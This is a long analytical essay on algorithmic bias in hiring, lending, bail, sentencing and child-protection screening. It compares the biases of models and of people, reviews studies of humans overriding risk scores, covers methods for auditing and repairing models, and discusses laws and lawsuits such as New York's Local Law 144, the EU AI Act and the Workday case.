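If all anyone knows about a man and a woman is that one is a doctor and the other is a nurse, statistics give a clear answer about which is more likely to be the doctor. Suppose 60 percent of doctors and 10 percent of nurses are men. The chance of a male doctor and a female nurse is then 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 percent, and the chance of a female doctor and a male nurse is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 percent. Since one of these must be true, the probability that the man is the doctor is 54/58, or 93 percent.

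GPT-4o and Claude both gave estimates close to people's. The researchers then described a stranger, Person X, who had judged that the man was more likely to be the doctor, and asked how fair Person X was. People gave about 3 on a seven-point scale, GPT-4o mostly gave 2, and Claude gave the lowest possible score. When Claude could share money with Person X, it gave nothing if Person X had said the man was more likely to be the doctor, and half if Person X had said the odds were equal. GPT-4o gave half in both cases.

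The models used the stereotype about as much as people did but condemned others more harshly for using it. Whether using it was biased is debatable, because the estimate may be correct. But a company that checks a model by asking it to evaluate stereotypes would learn very little about how the model will judge an actual man and woman.

### When the model favours the disadvantaged group

Gao and colleagues consider a gap in favour of Black applicants as undesirable as one against them, because a screener should treat people equally whatever their race. They are right to call it bias. A white applicant whom the model rejects because of his name has done nothing to deserve the rejection, and American law on disparate treatment protects him too.

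Bias in the opposite direction can still be less bias. For someone who cares how often an applicant's race changes the outcome, only the size of the gap matters, not its direction. By that standard, most of the later models in the yes-or-no test did better than real employers, and the models with Meta's description in the prompt did considerably worse.

Others would call the gap a correction, and in some cases it could work as one. Suppose a model passes 43 percent of Black applicants and 40 percent of white applicants to human interviewers, who then make offers to 23 percent of the Black applicants they interview and 25 percent of the equally good white ones. About 9.9 percent of all Black applicants and 10 percent of all white applicants get offers. The model's bias almost exactly cancels the interviewers' bias, and Black applicants would have received fewer offers if the model had been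 impartial.

The gap could also reflect a real difference in job performance. If Black applicants have had to overcome more to get the same résumé, they may be better at the job than white applicants whose résumés look identical. Favouring them would then make predictions more accurate, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' example of a model that adjusts for teachers' grudging recommendation letters. The internal correction that Karvonen and Marks tested would remove this advantage along with any unjustified one. But the applicants in these experiments were invented and have no job performance to measure, so the results can't show whether the models' preferences were accurate.

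However, the models' choices don't look like a correction for discrimination. A correction for sexism in hiring should help women most in the trades where they are rarest, but Rozado found that models tended to choose women more often in professions that already employ many women. Of the 70 professions, only carpentry showed no statistically significant preference for women. Most of the models that An and colleagues tested gave Black men lower scores. The tilt in the models' choices also disappears when the model reasons first and returns when the employer asks for only the best candidates, though neither changes how much discrimination an applicant has faced.

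This therefore seems best described as a new bias, often smaller than the old one and occasionally useful by chance. An employer that wants to offset its interviewers' prejudice would first have to measure that prejudice, then choose an adjustment of the right size and check whether the law permits it.

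## What happens when people decide with a machine's advice

In courts, welfare offices and many firms, a program gives advice and a person makes the decision. People are therefore affected by the bias of the two together, which can be larger or smaller than the bias of either alone.

Judges can create a gap between two groups when they override a score's recommendations. If the score recommends release for 80 of 100 defendants in each group, and judges jail 5 of those 80 in group A and 15 in group B, the release rates become 75 and 65 percent.

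Judges can also close a gap between groups by overriding recommendations. Suppose the score-based recommendation is release for 80 of 100 people in group A and 65 of 100 in group B. If judges jail 5 of the 80 and release 10 more people from group B, both groups have a release rate of 75 percent.

### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the points system that took effect in March 2011. Defendants got 7 points for having another case pending, and 2 each for a missed court date, a past misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug abuse. Someone with all four scored 13, the top of the "moderate" range. If they also couldn't prove that they had enough to live on, they got a 14th point, and the judge, who was shown only the category, would see "high risk" instead of "moderate".

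In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. About 90 percent of cases were in those categories, but in the months before the law, judges had decided against money bail in only 32 percent of them.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the prediction because the scoring didn't change. Lenient decisions became 50 percent more common in low- and moderate-risk cases. The law also told judges to consider the risk categories, so part of that increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30 to 40 percent increase in lenient decisions in borderline cases to the recommendation itself.

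Albright's explanation is that judges risk more blame for a wrongful release than for a wrongful detention, because only the release is visible. An official recommendation to release protects them from some of that blame.

Black defendants seem to have benefited less. Judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for white ones, according to The Intercept (2020). In a 2019 paper, Albright also found that judges in whiter counties responded more to the new advice. That can create a racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose one county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and its judges raise their release rate from 40 to 60 percent for both races. A second county has 500 of each and stays at 40 percent. Across the two counties, the release rate rises from 40 to 53 percent for white defendants but only to 43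 percent for Black defendants.

The policy also freed far fewer people than its designers might have hoped. If judges had always followed the advice, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). It rose by four, from 63 to 67 percent. (This counts everyone who got out of jail, including people who paid bail, so it moves less than the share whom judges released without money bail.)

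### Sentencing in Virginia and Pennsylvania

Virginia gives judges a risk score when they sentence people for certain felonies, aiming to send fewer low-risk offenders to prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But the prison population didn't fall, and the researchers detected no gain in public safety.

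In the 2019 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in racial disparity, but in the courts that used the score most, Black defendants' sentences became longer relative to those of white defendants. Another early abstract, preserved by the AI Incident Database (2019), reports racial disparities both in the score and in how judges applied it. Judges were more likely to follow a lenient recommendation when the defendant was white.

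Not every override is a mistake. Young people reoffend more often, so they tend to get high scores, but Virginia's judges were often lenient with them anyway. Many judges consider a 19-year-old less blameworthy than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. A judge who acts on that belief will look like a bad predictor, but predicting reoffending is only one of the judge's aims.

*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) found that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored the recommendations of a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020. A tool that judges ignore can neither reduce nor increase the bias in their decisions.

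### Whose overrides help

A judge who overrides a score may know something important that the score leaves out, or may be acting on a hunch. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) tried to find out which is more common, using bail decisions in a US city from October 2016 onwards.

Suppose a judge who followed a score would release 800 of 1,000 defendants. The judge still releases 800, but overrides the score by jailing 50 people it marked for release and releasing 50 it marked for jail. If 20 of those 50 released people commit misconduct, and 15 of the 50 jailed people would have, the overrides have caused five extra cases. Nobody can observe the 15, so Angelova and colleagues estimated such numbers from the random assignment of cases to judges, as other researchers have done for New York.

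In one study, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. They made more use of relevant facts the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events. In hiring, too, the managers who most often overruled a job test made worse hires.

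Public pressure changed judges' behaviour without improving it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to jail high-risk defendants. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a different result. Between 2017 and 2019, the court showed judges a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and withheld it in others. The judge then chose between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) analysed the early data from one judge. Seeing the score made little difference to the judge's decisions overall. It may have led to gentler treatment of women and stricter treatment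 of risky men, and it had little effect on any racial bias.

The program calculated a score even when the judge didn't see it, so *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) could compare the judge's decisions with the score, the judge's decisions without it, and the score's recommendations alone. Seeing the score didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following the score alone would have been worse than letting the judge decide. In about a fifth of the cases where the judge didn't see the score, the judge accepted a signature when the score would have led to a recommendation of cash bail.

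This could be consistent with the finding that most judges override badly. A judge in Dane County could belong to the skilled 10 percent, or the Wisconsin score could be a weaker predictor than the one in the other city. But a court can't assume either that its judges do better than a score or that they do worse.

### The Allegheny screening tool

In child protection, people have often reduced the bias that a score would have produced by itself. The best-studied case is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Staff there take reports about children who may be neglected and decide which families to investigate. Since August 2016, they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the tool in detail.

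The tool uses county records, such as earlier reports about the family and any time its members have spent in jail, but not race. It predicts whether the county, if it investigates, will remove a child from home within two years, and usually shows staff a score from 1 to 20. If the score is above 17 and the family has a child aged 16 or under, staff instead see an instruction to investigate, and they need a supervisor's approval to override it.

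The label, whether a child is removed, is a weak point because the county itself makes that decision. The tool could therefore learn the county's habits, much as a lending model can learn the habits of loan officers.

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a high score and nobody else.

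| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The comparison slightly overstates how much staff reduced the disparity. The score alone would have had the county investigate 58 percent of all children, considerably more than staff did, and a gap in percentage points tends to grow as the rates rise. But staff also reduced the relative disparity. Black children would have been 36 percent more likely than white children to be investigated under the score alone, compared with 16 percent when staff used the score to decide.

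An earlier version of this analysis found the score more accurate than the staff. After the county supplied corrected data, the staff were slightly more accurate, with 50.4 percent of decisions correct compared with 48.4 percent for the score. Stapleton and colleagues now think the data can't show which is more accurate. The analysis also counts a decision as correct if it matches what the county later did, and staff may reasonably have other aims.

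Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the score-alone comparison is purely theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to make the decision. They compared staff decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving only white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. Among reports with the highest scores, which staff are told on screen to investigate, the gap fell by 6 points, or about 65 percent.

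So the staff narrowed the gap in the scores, and the on-screen instruction seems to have narrowed the gap in the staff's own decisions. The second effect is less certain. The table shows almost no change after the tool was introduced, perhaps because it covers fewer years and counts children instead of reports. The overall gap also widened again over time, although the improvement at high scores lasted. Two of the three researchers in the 2026 study helped develop the tool.

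A racial gap can also narrow because white families fare worse. NCCPR (2019), a group that campaigns against needless removals of children, pointed out that an earlier evaluation had found a smaller racial gap in opened cases partly because the county opened more cases on white families. Being investigated is frightening, and few people would call it progress to narrow the gap by investigating more white families.

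The newer study partly answers this. After the tool arrived, the share of reports that staff investigated without confirming any allegation fell from 24.8 to 20.2 percent for Black children and from 21.7 to 17.8 percent for white children. The rate at which staff overlooked children whom the county removed within six months also fell, by 22 percent for white children but only 11 percent for Black children. Both measures depend on decisions by the county's investigators, who may be biased themselves.

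### A randomised trial in Colorado

Hospital records are a better check, because child-protection staff don't write them. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills used them in *Better Together* (2026, not the hiring study of the same name), which reports a trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which families to investigate. They could see a score like Allegheny's only for a randomly selected group of families. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022.

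Children in families with a visible score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That figure alone could be due to chance, but the researchers' broader index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, also improved. The teams didn't investigate more families or simply focus on those with high scores. Their notes suggest that a quick summary of a family's past left them more time to discuss the family's current situation, which the score didn't take into account.

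Teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child in the lower half of predicted risk than a non-Black child with similar risk, while teams with the score investigated both at about the same rate. The trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared, and Grimon and Mills urge caution about this finding.

They also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. It would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did even without a score, with no sign that harm to those children would have fallen more. In this county, the score seems to have corrected one bias in the staff's decisions, and the staff seem to have limited the effect of other biases in the score.

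*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a trial in Northampton County that randomised whether supervisors saw a risk score for each of 4,752 reports of child maltreatment. Supervisors who saw a score directed more services and foster-care placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The trial found no evidence that racial disparities grew.

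### Picking up a machine's bias

People can correct a program's bias only if they notice it or at least disagree with its results, and experiments suggest that they often do neither.

In a 2025 University of Washington study by Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and two colleagues, 528 people chose job candidates with or without simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or the advice favoured no race. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 percent of cases. The bias came from the recommendations, and requiring a human to make the final choice would have done little to prevent it.

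Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, gave volunteers a simulated medical task, sorting images into two classes. Some had help from an AI system that always made the same kind of error. They copied its errors and kept making them when they later did the task without help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), a later study of the same problem, describes the task as easy enough to do well unaided and the AI's mistakes as noticeable. It found that warning people beforehand reduced the effect.

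In these medical experiments, "bias" means a predictable error and doesn't involve a protected group. The experiments also measured what happened soon after the help stopped, so they can't show whether a recruiter would still favour the wrong people a year later. But the 2026 study cites a case in which doctors unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

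Repeated use of a biased AI system can create a feedback loop. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot found that people who kept interacting with biased AI systems became more biased. This happened in several kinds of task, including one with a widely used text-to-image program. In hiring, recruiters' decisions could gradually move towards a biased program's advice, and those decisions would then train the next program.

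A machine's advice can also make people less biased, as it did for the evaluators who stopped scoring women lower than men once they saw an AI system's scores. Whether advice spreads bias or reduces it depends largely on whether the program or the person was more biased to begin with.

### When oversight works

The social workers had some advantages over the bail judges. They had the caller's account of what was wrong, which the score ignored, and the Colorado teams had practised on examples where following the score would be a mistake. They also had to agree on a decision as a group. A bail judge decides alone in a few minutes and, as Albright argues, has more to fear from a wrongful release than from a wrongful detention. This gives the judge a reason to reject lenient advice whenever a defendant seems threatening, and prejudice can affect who seems threatening.

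The volunteers who followed biased hiring advice were in an even weaker position because they had no outcome to check the advice against. Each recommendation could look reasonable even though the overall pattern was unfair.

These explanations are plausible, but no study has tested them against each other. In Colorado, some racial and social gaps narrowed more when the team was larger, but nobody assigned team sizes at random. Courts and child-protection offices also ask people to decide different things, so crediting any one feature would be rash.

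### What courts and firms would have to record

Most institutions couldn't tell which of these was happening, because the final decisions look the same. For example, three courts could each release group A 10 percentage points more often than group B for different reasons, even though the two groups are equally risky.

| | Gap in judges' first opinions | Gap in the score's recommendations | Gap in final decisions |
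|---|---|---|---|
| First court | 10 points | 0 points | 10 points |
| Second court | 0 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Third court | 0 points | 0 points | 10 points |

Judges in the first court ignore the score and act on their own bias. In the second, they adopt the score's bias. In the third, neither the judges' own decisions nor the score showed a gap between groups at first, but the judges accept lenient advice more readily for group A. The second court needs a better score, but that would not help the third, which could instead require a supervisor to approve overrides, as Allegheny does.

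To distinguish them, a court would have to record each judge's opinion before showing the score, but courts seldom have such records. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that even in the Wisconsin data, when a judge agreed with a visible score, nobody can tell what the judge would have done without it. But writing down a first opinion might make judges stick to it. Hiding the score in a random tenth of cases would avoid that problem and show how judges decide unaided, though only on average.

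The court would also need to record the recommendation, the final decision, the reason for any override and what happened afterwards. Recording reasons would help distinguish a judge who is lenient with young defendants on principle from one who is lenient with white defendants. The results should be available for each judge, since a court-wide average could hide the difference between the few who improve on the score and the many who don't.

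One judge's record may include too few cases to show whether the judge treats two groups differently. If a judge overrides 5 of 80 release recommendations in group A and 15 of 80 in group B, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. With 20 recommendations in each group, the same difference in rates could easily be due to chance. An employer that hires for a few posts a year would have to combine several years' records, and by then it may have replaced both the program and the recruiters.

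## Whether machine bias is easier to find and correct

An employer that fills only a few posts a year may wait a long time before its records show whether its recruiters are biased. If it uses a program, it can test 10,000 made-up applicants in an afternoon. If the program is biased, engineers can change it, while a recruiter may have to unlearn habits formed over a career. David Moschella makes this argument in *AI Bias Is Correctable. Human Bias?*, part of a series in which ITIF, a technology think tank, answers critics of the industry. He accepts that AI can be biased, but thinks it only has to do better than the alternatives, and that businesses and governments have "strong incentives" to correct its biases.

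His only example of a machine bias that has been fixed is in face recognition, and he cites no study of attempts to correct people's biases. The argument also depends on somebody being able to find the bias, knowing how to remove it, and having a reason to do so, and these conditions aren't always met together.

### Who can run the test

Rerunning a program with an applicant's name or sex changed shows whether the change affects its output. Finding out how much results differ between groups of real applicants, or whether a fairer program would work as well, requires more access than this test does.

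| What the tester has | What the tester can find out |
|---|---|
| Permission to submit invented applicants | Whether changing one trait changes the result |
| Records of real applicants and their groups | How large the gap is in practice |
| What happened to those people afterwards | Whether the program misjudges one group more often |
| The training data and the means to retrain | Whether a program with a smaller gap would work as well |

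Researchers can do much of this with people too. Kline and colleagues sent invented applications to 108 large companies without asking the companies' permission. But they couldn't run the test before any real applicant was affected, or change a recruiter slightly and check whether the new version did better.

Outsiders often have less access to hiring software than to recruiters. They can send invented applications to an employer, but they can't tell whether a rejection came from the software or from a person who read the file later. The vendor controls the software, the employer holds the applicants' records, and both may lack data on applicants' race.

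A tester with full access to a lender's model and data can sometimes prove that no fairer linear model exists. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) describes a method that searches every possible linear model, meaning one that adds up weighted facts about the applicant. It looks for one with a smaller gap between groups than the lender's model that doesn't refuse more good borrowers or approve more bad ones. If it finds none, no such linear model exists, though a more complicated model might still do better. A rejected applicant almost never has the access this method requires.

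### New York's audit law

New York City has tried to address the access problem by making employers pay for tests and publish the results. Local Law 144 has, since July 2023, required employers that use an automated hiring tool to have an independent auditor check it every year. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

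Few employers have published audits. Gaebler and colleagues cite a count of only 19 in the law's first six months. When Wright and colleagues (2024) searched the websites of 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The city's rules apply only if the employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one of several equal factors therefore doesn't have to publish an audit, even if nobody with a low score gets an interview.

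In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the city's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". City officials had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the responsible department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

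Even an honest audit can miss a large bias. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) show that this method can underestimate bias. They work for Holistic AI, a firm that sells audits. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of those are men, a man is nine times as likely as a woman to get an interview.

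*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. The law doesn't require ratios for age or disability. An employer that leaves hiring entirely to recruiters doesn't have to publish any ratio under this law, so on paper New York now has stricter requirements for hiring software than for human recruiters.

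### Ways to repair a model

An engineer who finds a bias can change what the model predicts, the examples it learns from, the cutoff, or the model itself. Changing what the model predicts worked well in the hospital program, where it removed 84 percent of the excess illness among black patients, but it requires having something better to predict.

Reweighting makes some past cases count for more than others during training. Suppose an employer's records cover 100 men and 100 women who were equally good, and it hired 60 of the men and 30 of the women, or 45 percent overall. The engineer gives each hired woman a weight of 1.5 and each hired man a weight of 0.75, so that each group counts as 45 hires. Rejected women get a weight of 0.79 and rejected men 1.38, so that each group counts as 55 rejections. Learning that women were rejected more often then no longer improves the model's predictions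 on the weighted data. Balancing the data, as Lee proposes, can't do this by itself. But if the men had actually been better candidates, the same weights would teach the model something false.

Changing the cutoff is simpler. If a bank that refuses anyone with a default risk above 10 percent approves too few women, it could raise the limit for women to 12 percent. This may reduce accuracy only slightly, as it did in the New York bail simulation. The legal problem may be much larger, because refusing a man with an 11 percent risk while lending to a woman with the same risk is disparate treatment.

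The explanations Lee hopes AI systems will give for their decisions may not help much with repairs, because knowing which inputs drive a gap doesn't tell an engineer how to close it. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), Blattner, Stark and colleagues tested models for consumer loans, using recommendations from companies that sell tools for explaining such models. Dropping the inputs most closely linked to the gap didn't significantly improve fairness, and it made predictions considerably worse. Programs that searched automatically for fairer models did better, and the gains carried over to a second set of applicants with a different make-up. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports a similar advantage for automated methods.

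### Equally accurate models with different gaps

The automated searches work because many different models can be equally accurate. Suppose a lender gets applications from 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group would repay. One model wrongly approves 20 men who would default and wrongly refuses 20 women who would repay, so it approves 70 men and 30 women. A second model wrongly approves 10 people and wrongly refuses 10 in each group, so it approves 50 men and 50 women. Both models are right about 160 of the 200 applicants, but the gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points for the first and zero for the second.

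A lender that checks only accuracy has no reason to prefer the second model. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that with some effort, a lender can "almost certainly" find a model with a smaller gap than its first model has.

The easiest way to search for a less discriminatory model is to train the same kind of model repeatedly on slightly different samples of the data. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, did this thousands of times with public data on income, employment and mortgages. Across the models, the gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 points. Each model cost a few thousandths of a cent to train, and after about 60 models, training another could be expected to narrow the gap by only hundredths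 of a point.

Those figures probably overstate how well the method works. Each model learned from a sample of at most 3,000 records, and Hays and colleagues warn that lenders often have hundreds of thousands or millions, which should make retrained models more alike. The 20-point gap is also between the models at the two extremes, and a model that looks best in one test may owe part of its lead to luck.

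Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, measured how much of the reduction in bias carries over to new people. They trained 100 models, picked the one with the smallest gap between groups on one set of people, and tested it on another. On a standard income dataset, its gap on the new people was 0.6 to 4.5 points smaller than the average for the 100 models, depending on the type of model. Accuracy rose by about a point in some cases and fell by up to two in others. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, picking the model this way made no significant difference.

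These gains are modest, though a lender could get them with almost no loss of accuracy. But they are measured against an average model, and a real lender would probably have kept the most accurate one it could find. Switching from that model to a fairer one is more likely to reduce accuracy.

The search also leaves a record of the models a firm rejected. The model that Laufer and colleagues chose had the smallest gap on new people 73 percent of the time with one type of model, but only 30 percent of the time with another. An honest firm will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to have been fairer. If courts treat this as proof of discrimination, firms will have a good reason not to search.

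### Repairs that stop working

Adding a sentence to the prompt can reduce a language model's bias, but this does not always work. In 2023, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 2 to make 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan, while varying the person's age, sex and race. It tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour older people. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal greatly reduced these differences. Similar instructions failed on newer models in more realistic tests by Karvonen and Marks. Their method of correcting bias inside the model worked more reliably.

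Success in one setting is little evidence that a repair will work in another. The problem is worse for anyone who has only old data, as a court usually does. Laufer and colleagues show that it is nearly always possible to build a rule with perfect accuracy on one set of past applicants and no gap between groups on another, by memorising the applicants. Such a rule would be useless for the next applicant. A repair has to be tested on people the engineers haven't seen, preferably while the system is in use.

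### Three years inside a lender

The most detailed outside check of a model in use concerns Upstart, an American company whose software approves and prices consumer loans, partly using data about borrowers' education. After an advocacy group argued that such data could penalise graduates of historically Black colleges, Upstart agreed in December 2020 to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model. The firm's last report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), gives an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

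The monitor found no strong evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race or sex, but Upstart's model did approve Black applicants less often than white applicants, by a margin large enough to matter. The monitor then found an alternative that would probably have narrowed the gap, but Upstart had already replaced the model.

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's advice on testing later versions, except on how much accuracy a lender should give up for fairness. Suppose the current model scores 80 on some measure of accuracy, and its score on new borrowers could plausibly be from 79.2 to 80.8. A fairer model scores 79.5. The monitor would accept it because its score is within the range expected of the current model. Upstart compares the two models directly. That comparison may be precise enough to show that the fairer model is half a point worse, in which case Upstart would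 reject it. Relman Colfax warned that if a fairer model has to match the old one exactly, lenders may "rarely if ever" adopt one.

Upstart had a business reason for its position, since it depends on investors who care a lot about accurate predictions. The law doesn't clearly settle the matter, and the monitor admitted that a court might side with Upstart. The answer also depends on what the model is meant to predict. The fairer model was practically as good as the old one at predicting default alone, but Upstart also wants to predict who will repay early.

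Upstart later told the monitor that it had developed a better fix, in which a second model checks the first one's results for group differences and training continues until they shrink. It planned to use this only if a group's approval rate fell below 80 percent of the comparison group's, although the monitor had recommended acting at 90 percent. Upstart had cooperated for three years, which few lenders would do, but the monitorship ended before anyone outside the company had checked whether the new method worked.

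### Correcting people

Mullainathan's low opinion of bias training seems justified. Chang and colleagues (2019) tested a one-hour online diversity course on about 3,000 employees of a large international company. The course improved some attitudes but had little effect on behaviour, especially among the white and male employees who held most of the power.

Hiding applicants' identity has a mixed record. In a French experiment, Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) randomly removed names and other identifying details from résumés that the public employment service sent to firms. The firms, which had volunteered to take part, became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. Many had apparently been making allowances for minority candidates with weaker résumés, and couldn't do so once the identifying details were gone. Hiding names might work better at firms that discriminate,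 but those firms are less likely to volunteer.

Structured interviews are more promising. Every applicant gets the same questions, and interviewers score the answers by fixed criteria. In a review of decades of research, Sackett and colleagues (2022) found that these interviews predicted job performance better on average than the other common selection methods, and that the differences between Black and white applicants' scores were fairly small. This is indirect evidence, because a small difference in scores doesn't show that bias is small. The audit by Braun and colleagues also suggested that fixed criteria reduce discrimination.

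The best evidence that people can become less biased comes from basketball. The economists Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers found that NBA referees called relatively more fouls on players of a different race from their own, and in May 2007 the finding became national news. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2018) looked at later seasons and found that the bias had continued after the years covered by the original study but disappeared once the news came out. The league told the researchers that it hadn't changed the referees' training or incentives, so the publicity is the most likely cause.

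Referees are easier to correct than most people because they work in public and the league records every foul, so they knew that anyone could repeat the calculation. A recruiter who reads about bias in hiring can assume that the article is about other recruiters. But the unexplained racial gap in mortgage underwriters' decisions fell by roughly 6 percentage points even though they don't work in public. Bhutta and colleagues attribute this to better compliance with fair lending law. The drop is larger than any that Laufer and colleagues got from retraining.

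It also took more than two decades, whereas an engineer can retrain a model in minutes. The machine's advantage is therefore mainly speed and cost. Asking people to be fairer does little, but measuring their decisions and holding them accountable can reduce their bias considerably. Models need the same measurement to improve.

### Who has a reason to pay

American law gives companies a reason to look for fairer models, though a weaker one than before. A company can lose a disparate impact case even if its practice serves a legitimate business need, if another practice would have met that need with a smaller gap between groups. This is why lenders care about searching for alternatives.

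In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The order didn't repeal the statutes, and people can still sue, but a rejected applicant has much less access to a company's records than a federal agency does.

Some states have moved the other way. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, which the attorney general had accused of failing to test its AI lending model for disparate impact. California rules that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep related data for four years. The retention requirement removes one obstacle that Kleinberg and colleagues worried about, at least for employers in California.

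The leading private lawsuit shows how slow this route can be. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against applicants like him. The court rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be an "agent" of the employers that used it, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). The ruling on agents matters for correcting bias because employers usually can't retrain a tool they have bought, while the vendor can fix it for all its customers at once.

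In May 2025 the court let the age claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, HR Dive reported, but the judge refused to dismiss the claims. In June she also let claims under California law proceed, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools are biased. More than three years after Mobley sued, the court was still working out which laws apply to the software, though Workday could have tested it for bias in far less time.

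The European Union's AI Act will require companies that supply high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, to test them in advance and have procedures for detecting, preventing and correcting bias. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Timeline* confirms that they will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into products.

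The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which delayed them, also makes bias easier to find. A company can't measure a gap between ethnic groups without knowing people's ethnicity, and European privacy law restricts the use of such data. The original act let suppliers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The new law, in force since 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, extends this permission to companies that use those systems and to suppliers and users of other AI. High-risk suppliers still have more than a year before the act obliges them to look for bias.

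### Testing both repairs at once

A company that expects a lawsuit or a scandal does have the "strong incentives" Moschella describes, but they don't reliably produce corrections that outsiders can check. A lender could let outsiders test whether models are easier to correct than people. It would randomly assign real applicants to its current model, a corrected model, loan officers working as usual, or loan officers who see their own approval rates for each group every month. The outsiders would choose the measure of bias in advance and keep the records. The lender would also have to approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, to learn how many repay.

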